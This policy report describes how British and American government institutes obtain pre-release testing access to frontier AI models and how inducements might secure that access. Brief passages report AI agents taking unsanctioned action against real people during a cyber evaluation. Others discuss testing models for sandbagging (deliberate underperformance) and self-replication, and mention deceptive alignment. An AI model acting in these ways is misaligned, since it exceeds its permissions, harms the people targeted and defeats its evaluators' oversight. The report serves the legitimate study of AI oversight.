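# How governments obtain access to AI models for testing before release

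## What governments ask for when they ask to test a model before release

Pre-deployment testing access gives outsiders the permission and technical means to test an AI model before its developer releases it. Governments have sought it since 2023 for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and usually have no legal duty to hand them over, so a government that wants to run its own tests needs the company's cooperation. Access can range from a few days of typing questions into the kind of interface customers use to months of testing unreleased prototypes and meeting regularly with the company's engineers.

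Britain tests models through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American counterpart is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The centre has had three names since 2023 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

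### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, and how well its refusals and filters hold up, in areas where misuse or malfunction could cause serious harm. Deciding which models need one is partly guesswork. UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that it picked systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using the computing power used to train them as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems.

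The standard cybersecurity exercise is "capture the flag", in which the model gets a command line and other software tools and has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. In December 2024 US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI, the US AI Safety Institute, was the American centre's first name). US AISI gave the model 40 such challenges from public competitions, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best of the comparison models. A cyber range is a harder test, a simulated network in which the model has to exploit a chain of weaknesses and carry an attack from first entry to the end without help. By spring 2026 two models had completed one of UK AISI's simulated attacks, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*, though UK AISI cautions that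 its ranges lack the active defenders of a well-protected real network.

In biology and chemistry, governments worry that a model could give an amateur the skill of a specialist. Testers ask the model written questions and grade the laboratory protocols it produces. They also run "uplift" studies, which compare people using the model with people who have only the internet. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) includes a study in which non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This result does not show that the same people could have carried out the protocol in a laboratory.

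Loss of control is harder to test because it involves a system escaping human oversight. Testers mostly measure abilities that escape would require, such as self-replication (a system copying itself onto other computers) or "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly in a test). Success rates on UK AISI's simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. At that point the institute had no evidence of models attempting either behaviour spontaneously. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

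### Why governments want results before release

Buying a subscription and testing a model on the day it comes out is a poor way for a government to assess it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the safeguards on a commercial product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits may leave too few trials for a statistically sound result. By release day, any danger that the tests reveal has also already reached the public.

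Earlier results give the developer time to repair its safeguards, and give ministers and agencies some warning of what criminals or hostile states may soon be able to do. Governments also know things about threats that companies do not. In the o1 exercise, specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the records of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model's strengths might mean for real attacks.

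### How access varies

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: how far into the model the tester can reach, how much the company tells the tester about the model, and how long the tester has. When the tester is a government, it also matters who sees the results and whether the government can delay the release.

With the shallowest access, the tester sends prompts through an ordinary interface and reads the replies. A refusal is then hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to answer or may only have learned not to. Testers therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard model, a version without some or all of the refusals and filters. One common kind is called "helpful-only". In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, NIST reported that developers "frequently" supply US testers with such versions. Charnock and colleagues still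 class this as "black-box" access, since the tester sees only what the model writes, which sometimes includes its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before answering).

"Grey-box" access adds some of the system's internal data. This might include the scores that safety filters assign to each message, or log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next word or word fragment. A tester can use log-probabilities to estimate directly how likely a dangerous answer is, instead of sampling many replies and counting the dangerous ones. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own data and can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

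"White-box" access lets testers examine all of the model's internal computations. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can stay on the company's servers, because testers can work through a controlled interface or on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted this on a closed model. Companies have reason to be cautious about each deeper level of access. Log-probabilities alone can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and attackers could use a leaked list of filter weaknesses.

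Governments also want to keep their test questions secret. UK AISI wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its queries, because a developer that can read the questions could in principle prepare a model for them.

Testing early involves a compromise, because the earlier the test, the less the model may resemble the eventual product. The version of o1 that the two institutes tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. It also had enough trouble with software tools and output formatting that the testers had to adapt their own programs to it. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but it is an open question how similar the proxy would have to be.

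In UK AISI's 2024 plan, the length of testing depended on the tier. A light round of automated tests would take one to two weeks, including the report. The most thorough round, with full expert red-teaming (specialists trying to draw harmful behaviour out of the model), could take several weeks. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

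The results may go to the developer, to other parts of government or to the public. OpenAI received the initial o1 findings before the release, and the institutes then published a technical report. Within the US government, results can also go to a taskforce on AI and national security, which included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Results may not be published. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

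Testing does not in itself give a government any say over the release date. The o1 report came with a disclaimer against reading its results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

### Two contrasting requests

Governments' requests for access can differ widely, as two cases show. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes UK AISI's work on the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, concerns "covered frontier models", those that the NSA finds to pass a classified threshold of cyber capability (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It also provides for "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together to receive such a model before its general release.

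| | UK AISI and OpenAI, 2025 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding ways around biological safeguards | Assessing advanced cyber capability |
| Depth | Helpful-only models, safeguard prototypes, the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, internal policy guidance | "Access" to the model, without further detail |
| Timing and duration | Continuous from May, through two product releases in July and August | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
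| Results | More than a dozen vulnerability reports to OpenAI; a public summary | Classified benchmarking; assessments to developers "as appropriate" |
| Power to delay release | None; voluntary | None; voluntary |

The order sets specific timing but barely addresses the depth of access, which it left to a framework that agencies had 60 days to design. The British arrangement had no fixed window but allowed deep access. OpenAI built custom configurations and switched off particular protections so that testers could probe the parts separately. Anthropic gave both governments similar access. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with design documents and live filter scores. These are the companies' own accounts of collaborations they were pleased with, but UK AISI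 agreed that the work had required in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details.

### Access, reporting, audit and licensing

Government access is easy to confuse with three other arrangements. In one, a company reports its own results, and the government reads what the company chose to test and write down but has no access to the model. Such a report can contain very little information. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which METR, a non-profit evaluator, received only an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones.

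In a private audit, an outside organisation such as METR or Apollo Research tests the model. The auditor may get access as deep as any government's, but the company usually picks the auditor, and the state may learn no more than the public does. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that AI safety claims still rest "entirely" on evaluations by companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is a slight overstatement, given the British and American government tests, but when those tests are voluntary, the company still decides whether to give the tester access.

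A licence is legal permission that a company must have before it can release a model. A government can have deep access to a model without the power to license it, as in the UK's work with OpenAI. It could also, in theory, grant licences based on paperwork alone, without running any tests. Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. UK AISI also has a scientific reason not to license models, because in 2024 it judged the field too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. For cars in the United States, a single federal agency runs crash tests, shares the data and sets national safety standards. CAISI's remit covers only part of the equivalent job for AI.

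### The two institutes and their names

Both bodies began in 2023 as "AI Safety Institutes". UK AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of that year. The US body changed its emphasis along with its name in June 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a turn towards the potential of commercial AI, with evaluations of safety and vulnerabilities to continue. A year later, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* said the centre's core function was largely the same and that it still lacked permanent legal standing.

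The centre's latest name comes from a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The new term covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations. The centre has $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader.

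- **2023:** Britain and the United States create their institutes. UK AISI starts evaluations in November.
- **February 2024:** UK AISI reports that pre-deployment testing has begun.
- **April 2024:** The two institutes agree to test models jointly.
- **By September 2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic reach agreements with the American institute.
- **November and December 2024:** The institutes publish joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.
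- **February 2025:** Britain's institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025:** The American institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **May 2026:** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI sign agreements with CAISI.
- **June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **Autumn 2026:** CAISI becomes CAISSI, after the terminology order of 29 September.

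## Trading inducements for access

A government with no power to demand a model can offer the developer an inducement, which is a benefit given in return for access. The theory of inducements comes mostly from research on relations between states, especially American attempts to persuade hostile governments to give up nuclear weapons programmes. Those governments differ from AI companies in many ways, but in both settings two parties who do not fully trust each other want to exchange things that are hard to value and that often change hands at different times.

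### The exchange model

Miroslav Nincic (2006), in *The Logic of Positive Engagement*, distinguished two ways an inducement can work. A "trading carrot" outweighs the recipient's reasons for refusing without changing its goals. A "catalytic carrot" changes the recipient's own interests, so that later concessions require smaller inducements. The conference paper *Positive Incentives and the Challenge of North Korean and Iranian Nuclear Programs* (2008) calls these the "exchange model" and the "catalytic model". Under the exchange model, a government offers a specific benefit for a specific concession.

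Nincic sets two conditions for such a trade. First, the recipient must value the benefit more than what it loses by making the concession, which can include its goals, its credibility and some support among its core backers. The smallest benefit it would accept is its "reservation price", a term from auctions, and a deal is possible only if the offerer values the concession more than that. Second, both parties must be able to deliver what they promise, so that each feels secure in the bargain.

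*The trouble with carrots* (Drezner, 1999) looked more closely at what that security requires. Every deal has transaction costs from bargaining, monitoring and enforcement, and these can exceed the gains from trade. Monitoring is difficult when one side sees only an outcome that could have several causes. For example, states watch for secret nuclear tests by measuring seismic activity, so a state that cheats can blame an earthquake, and an honest state can be falsely accused. In 1997 the United States accused Russia of breaking the test ban after unusual seismic activity in the Kara Sea. It took several months and a review by outside experts to establish that a nuclear blast could not have caused the activity.

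Even when both sides can see everything, the side that receives its benefit first has no immediate reason to keep the rest of the bargain, and between states no court can force it to. Drezner's work therefore adds a third condition to Nincic's two, that each side must be able to check what the other has done. Access to an AI model only partly meets this condition. A government can see that it has received a model, but it can less easily tell whether the company plans to release that version or is using a stronger one internally.

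The kind of benefit offered affects how long the sender keeps its leverage. Drawing on earlier research, Nincic reports that nondurable goods have the most long-term value as trade inducements, because the recipient keeps needing more, and that many capital goods have the least, especially those that give the recipient country the sender's own industrial capability.

### How the trades turned out

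Nincic thinks inducements work best on a government with a shaky hold on power, because the benefits might please the new supporters it needs. Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq did not need new supporters in the 1980s. The United States took Iraq off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, restored diplomatic relations and provided credit guarantees of $1.1 billion a year in 1988 and 1989. But Iraq continued its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

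Libya is Nincic's main example of inducements succeeding. By the late 1990s its economy was weak and opposition was growing, and it asked for better relations in secret talks with Britain and the Clinton administration. It handed over two agents for trial over the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, and the United Nations suspended its sanctions. In 2001 the Bush administration pressed Libya to accept full responsibility and compensate the victims' families. Libya complied, and in 2003 the United States let the UN lift the sanctions permanently. That December Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Bush administration officials credited the invasion of Iraq, but Nincic replies that the negotiations began years earlier. This timing shows that Libya wanted a deal before the invasion, but it doesn't establish why Libya gave up the weapons programmes when it did.

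The deal with North Korea went worse. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea was to freeze its nuclear programmes and admit international monitors. The United States promised light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Nincic doubts that these benefits ever matched the value of nuclear weapons to a government that feared an American attack, or that either side believed the other's promises. Drezner points to the timing, because North Korea received fuel oil years before it had to allow the inspections that would show whether it had already tried to build a bomb. American intelligence later found a secret uranium enrichment programme, while North Korea complained that the United States had neither lifted its sanctions nor supplied the reactors.

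Nincic describes Iran mostly as a series of missed chances. In 1995 President Rafsanjani arranged a multibillion-dollar deal with the American oil company Conoco, but President Clinton blocked it. The European Union later offered economic concessions in return for a permanent halt to uranium enrichment. Nincic judges that this offer must have looked trivial next to the prestige and security the nuclear programme promised, and that Iran had too many centres of power to be sure of keeping its side of the bargain. A much larger trade was agreed in 2015, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Think positive* calls inducements "very effective" in securing it. The United States withdrew from that deal three years later, and the risk of such a reversal gives any recipient a reason to discount an offer.

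Nincic (2010), in *Getting What You Want*, re-examined North Korea, Iran and Libya, found that pressure had been relatively ineffective, and suggested only that inducements deserve more attention. Reardon (2010), in *Nuclear Bargaining*, also found support for inducements, which succeeded in North Korea, South Korea and Libya, while sanctions succeeded only in South Korea. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, used data from 1945 to 2012 and found that cooperative overtures with lasting commitments worked best at reversing nuclear programmes.

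Nuclear cases are few, and scholars disagree about what counts as success. Lawrence (2020), in *Normalization by Other Means*, describes one camp that took North Korea's secret enrichment programme as proof that the country was only buying time. *Nukes for sale cheap?* rates the Agreed Framework as more successful than many believe, despite the cheating, especially given the bleak alternatives. Both camps can accept that the deal froze North Korea's plutonium production, but plutonium was only one route to a bomb. A testing agreement could fail in a similar way if it covered only a company's public releases and the company kept its most dangerous model for internal use.

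### Libya after 2003

Both of Nincic's papers predate 2011, when NATO bombing helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Qaddafi, whom they killed. North Korea's government suggested that Libya should have kept its nuclear programme. On this view, the Libyan deal, Nincic's best example, is a reason to refuse such a trade.

*They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on Libya's nuclear decisions, finds that Libya resisted American and British demands between 1998 and 2003 because it lacked a credible assurance that the pressure would stop once it complied. The chapter rejects the alternative explanation that the threats were too weak.

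In Nincic's defence, Libya did get the sanctions relief it had bargained for, and the other side got an end to the weapons programmes. NATO intervened eight years later over a separate matter, Qaddafi's violence against Libyans. That is a fair defence of the 2003 trade, but it would do little to reassure the next government offered a similar deal. Libya had given up something it could not quickly rebuild in return for goodwill that others could withdraw. A developer that lets testers in takes a smaller risk of the same kind, because it cannot take back what they learn. It will want terms on what the government may do with the results.

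Libya is also an awkward example because much of its reward was an end to punishment. Newnham reports in *North Korea, Libya, and Iran* that most observers credited a patient campaign that combined sanctions and incentives. The case therefore cannot show how well inducements work without earlier penalties.

### What rewards cost

David Baldwin's 1971 article *The Power of Positive Sanctions* defined a reward relative to what the recipient expected at the time of the offer. A $100 bonus is not a reward to a worker who expected $200. Similarly, a penalty can lower someone's expectations until removing it counts as a reward, which is how the United States could bargain with Libya by offering to lift sanctions.

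Baldwin's best-known point is that a promise costs more when it succeeds, because the offerer then has to pay, while a threat costs more when it fails, because the threatener then has to carry it out or back down. Suppose honouring a promise and carrying out a threat would each cost a government 100. If both have a 90% chance of success, the promise costs 90 on average and the threat 10. At a 20% chance, the promise costs 20 and the threat 80. Baldwin infers that promises make most sense for concessions the other side is unlikely to make. A government unsure of its chances will also tend to keep its promises small and its threats large.

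Drezner uses the same asymmetry to explain why states so often choose threats, even against friends. In 1975 South Korea was trying to buy a plant that could have produced material for nuclear weapons. It also asked the United States for $1.5 billion in military loans. The United States could have granted the loans in exchange for South Korea dropping the plan. American officials instead threatened to stop about $500 million in loans and guarantees, along with military aid, and South Korea cancelled the purchase within months. The threat worked because the United States was already providing so much support. Drezner found no sign in the negotiators' recollections that the United States had offered anything new, but Reardon counts the case as a success for both inducements and sanctions.

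A state that expects many future disputes with an adversary does not want to strengthen it with gifts, so it tries sanctions first and offers a benefit only when those fail. The United States did this with North Korea in 1993 and 1994. Adversaries also struggle to trust each other's promises. Drezner expected inducements to be more common and more successful between democracies, where leaders suffer politically for breaking their word and outsiders can see more of what a government does.

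Drezner tested this on 191 American attempts, from 1950 to 1992, to win concessions by offering or withholding aid. The United States offered a benefit in 30 of the 51 attempts aimed at democracies and in 38 of the 140 aimed at other states. Democracies made the concession in 26 of those 30 cases, and other states in 25 of 38. The difference between these success rates is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. The United States also chose when to make an offer, presumably based on its chances of success, so offers made at random would probably succeed less often.

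### Objections to paying

Critics of inducements worry that a reward invites further demands. *In Search of Balance between Inducements and Sanctions* describes how North Korea's leader Kim Jong-il repeatedly reached an agreement, gained aid, and then canceled the agreement. Baldwin's definition helps explain how further demands can arise without bad faith. Once the recipient expects a payment, the payment no longer counts as a reward, and the next concession requires a new one.

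The usual answer is to provide inducements in stages. Nincic proposed this for Iran, with each reward matched to evidence of restraint. Drezner adds that parties have more to lose by cheating when they expect to deal with each other again, since a known cheat will struggle to find anyone willing to offer inducements. Staged inducements suit model access quite well because developers keep releasing new models, but each release also gives the developer an occasion to ask for more.

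Another objection is that offering inducements looks like appeasement. Baldwin observed that people think it honourable to fight and dishonourable to buy their way out. When North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, it was "unthinkable" that President Johnson would offer to buy it back. Nincic replies that people who insist on punishment should ask whether it matters more than a world without nuclear proliferation. This addresses the moral complaint, but not the worry that other states will learn that misbehaviour is rewarded. Neither complaint fits AI developers very well, since a company that declines a voluntary test has usually broken no rule. Voters may still object to giving public benefits to some of the richest companies in the world.

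The most important objection for AI testing is that a government may pay for access it would have got anyway. Baldwin noted that where most people comply anyway, penalising the exceptions costs a government far less than paying everyone else. If a government gave each of five developers a benefit worth $10 million in return for testing access, and four of them would have agreed for nothing, it would have spent $50 million to gain access to one more company's models. The concern is realistic because several leading developers have already signed voluntary agreements.

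A government can reduce the waste by paying only for what those agreements leave out, such as more time or deeper access. It will still have to guess the lowest payment each company would accept, and a company that hopes for payment has a reason to seem reluctant. Paying a willing partner can also make sense if the payment keeps it willing after a change of management or a bad test result. Baldwin expected rewards to make people more cooperative later and on other issues, and threats to make them less so.

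### What a government can offer an AI developer

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI systems that companies use internally, gives the fullest list of possible trades. It suggests that developers could show governments more of this internal use in exchange for benefits such as energy and better security. It also collects requests that companies had already made to the US government.

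In the table, "provided" means a government has supplied the benefit as part of testing, "proposed" means Stix and colleagues suggested it, and "requested" means a company asked for it. A government may grant permits or buy AI products for its own reasons, so these count as an exchange only if the company gives access in return. The last two columns show how Nincic's and Drezner's conditions apply to each offer.

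| Offer | Status | What would make the promise credible | Access it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testing | Provided by Britain and the United States | Findings reach the developer while tests are still running | Reduced-safeguard models and prototypes of safeguards |
| Threat intelligence | Provided in part, as expert opinions during the o1 test; dedicated threat-assessment teams proposed | Security clearances for company staff and a fixed schedule of briefings | Early tests in the areas that the briefings cover |
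| Security help | Proposed; requested by Anthropic | Assigned staff, a budget and joint exercises | Tests before a model enters internal use |
| Energy | Proposed; Anthropic requested 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Signed supply contracts with payments or penalties at each stage | Access to several generations of models |
| Land and permits | Proposed | Legal deadlines for decisions | A signed testing agreement that lasts as long as the permit |
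| Datasets | Proposed for security databases; OpenAI requested classified data for training custom models | A licence with fixed terms | Full tests of any model trained on the data |
| Purchasing | No direct proposal; OpenAI's custom national-security models come closest | A contract that a court can enforce | Tests of the version that the government buys |
| Relief from other rules | Proposed; OpenAI requested continued freedom to train on copyrighted material | A change in the law, or a binding waiver from the regulator | Tests that replace paperwork under the waived rule |

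Expert testing avoids many of the problems that Drezner describes. The developer gives access and receives findings in the same process, so neither side has to trust the other for long. Its engineers can also check whether a reported weakness is real. OpenAI and Anthropic have received findings that helped them repair their safeguards. Government testing is less valuable to a company that can get equally good testing from its own staff or a private evaluator, so governments have the most to offer where they know something that private testers do not.

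This makes threat intelligence a natural addition. It goes out of date quickly, like the nondurable goods in Nincic's account, so a company that values one briefing will probably want the next. But company staff cannot easily tell whether officials have held back the most useful material, and without clearances they may not be able to receive it at all. Anthropic has asked the US government to speed up clearances for AI professionals.

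Offering security help gives a company its own reason to grant access because, as Stix and colleagues point out, the government may need to tailor its protection to what a model can do and how the company uses it. The help they list includes physical protection for data centres, specialised training and priority response during incidents. A company could see guards and trainers arrive, but it would learn only in an emergency whether it had priority.

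Energy and permits are worth far more money but are harder to trade well. A power station takes years to build, and the developer may release many models in that time. The promise can also fail, as it did with the reactors North Korea was promised but never received. If the government insists on years of access first, the company bears the risk that the government won't deliver. But if the government delivers first, it has little left to withhold, because a finished power connection is hard to take back. Linking each stage of construction to a period of access would split the risk. Officials would also need to show that the company could not have expected the same permit anyway. If it did expect the permit, a demand for access in return is closer to a threat than a reward under Baldwin's definition.

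Datasets and purchases are easier to tie to a particular model. A government that lends classified data has an interest in testing any model the company trains on it, and a government that buys a model can require tests in the contract. Neither arrangement automatically covers the public version, which may differ substantially from the government's.

Relief from other rules costs the treasury little but may harm others. An exemption for training on copyrighted work comes partly at the expense of authors, and an exemption from a safety rule could remove more protection than the tests add. Officials may also lack the power to deliver the relief they promise, since courts and legislatures help determine what the law requires.

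Most of the expensive offers present the same difficulty. The American testing centre is small and cannot grant permits or supply electricity, so it would need other parts of government to honour any large bargain. The main thing it can promise on its own authority is its testers' work. Even if a trade like the one Stix and colleagues propose succeeded, the government would mainly receive documents, such as evaluation results and policies on who may use a model internally. A government that wanted to run its own tests would have to make that a condition of the trade.

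## Incremental incentives that change how a company works

A developer that trades access for a benefit can ask for another benefit at its next release. Under Miroslav Nincic's catalytic model, benefits change what the recipient wants, so it needs less inducement to cooperate later. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), law professor Yonathan Arbel proposes something similar for American AI companies, using tax credits, purchasing preferences and prizes.

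### How benefits can change a government's interests

Nincic first describes how punishment can backfire. A government under pressure from abroad can rally the public and brand its critics as foreign agents, even though sanctions are meant to turn the people who suffer from them against their government. Sanctions also create businesses that profit from shortages, and the people who run them want the confrontation to continue. In Iran, the underground economy grew to between 25% and 40% of all economic activity, and the traders who ran it, known as the "Trade Mafia", gained from American sanctions.

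Catalytic inducements work on the same groups in the opposite direction. When foreign powers seem less hostile, a government finds it harder to portray its opponents as traitors. Trade undercuts the smugglers and enriches businesses that need foreign customers. Aid can soften the unemployment and price rises that often come with reform. The government comes to depend more on people who gain from cooperation, so it has more reason to cooperate.

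This can happen only if the government needs new supporters. Nincic describes a government as in "unstable equilibrium" when its old backers can no longer keep it secure but its opponents are not yet strong enough to replace it. Such a government has to give some political room to groups it used to ignore. Saddam Hussein did not need new supporters in the 1980s, so American credit guarantees did not strengthen anyone who wanted a different policy. Hardship alone is not enough. North Korea's economy was in desperate condition when Nincic wrote in 2006, but there was little evidence that anyone outside the old guard influenced the government.

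Iran did have such people after 1997, when voters elected the reformer Mohammad Khatami president. Khatami called for a dialogue with the United States, which held back for fear of seeming to appease Iran. President Bush later included Iran in the "Axis of Evil" and also appealed to Iranians to support reform. Khatami feared that association with America would taint the reformers, so he urged them to stop seeking better relations. Outside support can hurt the people it is meant to help. A safety team inside an AI company could have the same problem if its colleagues came to see it as working for the government.

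The recipient's leaders may also see a danger to themselves, which gives them good reason to turn the offer down. If they take the benefits but refuse the demands of the groups that the benefits strengthen, they may lose power sooner. Nincic calls inducements that end this way "poison" carrots, a concept from the political scientist Paul Bracken.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a catalytic inducement has worked. In a later article, Nincic describes the aim as a change in interests that makes trades less and less necessary. But while the benefits continue, a recipient that cooperates to get them behaves much like one that now wants to cooperate. The clearest evidence would be cooperation that continued when a benefit was late or stopped. It would also be a good sign if each new concession required a smaller benefit than the last, or if cooperation continued after a change of leader.

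Libya, Nincic's best case, does not provide this evidence. Muammar Qaddafi's government appointed a Western-educated economist as prime minister to carry out reforms, and in 2005 announced faster privatisation and a freer media. Businesses that gained from foreign ties then had a reason to press for good relations. But Libya was still receiving the benefits of those relations, and it had made tentative economic reforms in the 1980s, before anyone offered it serious inducements. The inducements may have sped up a change that economic failure had already begun, which is a weaker result than changing a government's interests from outside.

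### Tax credits, purchasing preferences and prizes

Arbel's essay is about AI safety in general and does not mention Nincic. It proposes no reward for letting a government test an unreleased model, so applying its tools to testing access is an inference. Arbel's case for incentives is partly political. American politicians are reluctant to impose mandates while they see AI as a race with China, but senators can support a tax credit without arguing for restrictions on American companies. Arbel also argues that researchers do not yet know enough to write good safety rules, and that incentives could pay for some of the research those rules would need.

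The main proposal is a tax credit for safety research, set out in full in Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety*. They estimate that developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. Their precedent is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed what they spent additional money on. Arbel thinks AI safety is also neglected because of how companies allocate their resources, not because they lack them. OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to a safety team, but Arbel says the team got only 1% to 2%.

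A credit like this would matter when a research director decides which team gets the next engineers or chips. It would give the safety team a financial argument against rival teams, which is close to what Nincic describes inside a state. However, the success of the precedent, the Orphan Drug Act, cannot show what a tax credit would do on its own, because the Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales.

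TaxProf Blog lists adversarial robustness testing, which checks how well a system withstands deliberate attacks, among the spending the credit would reward. Congress could also make the credit cover the cost of preparing a model for government testers.

Any such credit might pay for research that companies would have done anyway. To limit this, the *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% credit only for companies that spend more on security research than they did the previous year. Companies would also have to publish their findings, with redactions where necessary, and keep a public policy on how they will scale up their models responsibly.

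How much this rule saves depends on which spending earns the credit. Suppose a company spent $100 million on research last year and spends $120 million this year. A 25% credit on this year's total would cost the government $30 million, more than the $20 million of extra research. A credit on the increase alone would cost $5 million, but each increase raises the baseline for the following year. A company that held its spending at $120 million would therefore earn no further credit, while one that alternated between $100 million and $140 million would earn $10 million every second year for the same average spending.

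Arbel would also give a credit to buyers. A business that chose a certified AI service over an uncertified one might get a tax credit worth 10% of the price of its tokens (the units of text by which developers charge). Foreign developers that wanted American customers would have to meet the same standard. Arbel says that Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. Inside a developer, the credit would give the sales department a reason to care about a certificate that previously mattered only to the safety team.

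The difficulty is deciding what to certify. Arbel's list includes resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and nobody can yet measure that resistance reliably. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. Testing access would be easier to certify than safety, because an official would only need to check whether the company let testers in.

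Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give companies that show leadership in safety priority in federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and government datasets for safety research. Arbel would also let a company patent a new safety technique but require it to license the patent at a modest royalty. At present, a company that publishes a technique pays for the research while its competitors use the result for free. Royalties would reward the company for sharing its work, but would also mean charging for safety techniques that researchers now often share for free.

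The last tool is prestige. A "Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal" would go to perhaps three organisations a year at a White House ceremony, and winners would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. A public ranking would track which companies were first to solve recognised safety problems. AI researchers already compete over benchmark scores and conference papers, and Arbel hopes to turn some of that competition towards safety. Arbel expects status to have a longer-lasting effect than a tax credit, and so relies heavily on prestige to change company culture.

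Arbel uses "culture" to mean the attitudes that guide people "when no one is looking", which affect, for example, whether a nurse reports an accident in surgery or keeps quiet to protect the surgeon. Culture matters in AI because engineers know about problems that officials would never think to ask about. Arbel wants companies to resemble "high reliability organizations", a term sociologists use for organizations that manage dangerous technology with few accidents, such as nuclear plants, air traffic control and aircraft carriers. The incentives would give more money and standing to the people inside each company who already care about safety, and others would copy them.

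David Baldwin's work on rewards suggests that the opposite could happen, because people who have come to expect a reward may feel punished when it ends. A company might then cut back on safety research as soon as the credit expired. The engineers who prepare models for outside tests will defend the tests after the credit ends if they find the results useful, but nobody will if only the company's tax department benefited.

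### A ladder for testing access

A government could apply these ideas to testing by asking for access in small steps. Each step would have its own reward and would make the next one cheaper or less frightening for the company. Some developers have already taken several of these steps without payment, so rewards would matter most for the steps a company has not yet taken.

| Step | Reward | Habit it could leave |
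|---|---|---|
| A named contact on each side | Faster security clearance and regular threat briefings for the company's contact | Someone inside the company has the job of making testing work |
| A shared test format | Several agencies accept one set of results | Engineers build new models to run with the testers' software |
| A standing secure connection | The government shares the cost and reports weaknesses during development | Staff connect each new model as a matter of routine |
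| Testing scheduled in every release plan | Preference in government purchasing and a fixed date for results | Product managers leave time for tests |
| Reduced-safeguard models by default | Public recognition and a tax credit for the cost of preparing them | Engineers produce a testing version alongside the product |

Having a named contact requires almost nothing, but it gives the government an ally whose standing in the company rises when testing goes well. To avoid the trouble Khatami had, the contact should be a respected engineer or manager who can bring back something colleagues want, such as a warning about a new kind of attack. A lobbyist in the role probably wouldn't change the company's daily work.

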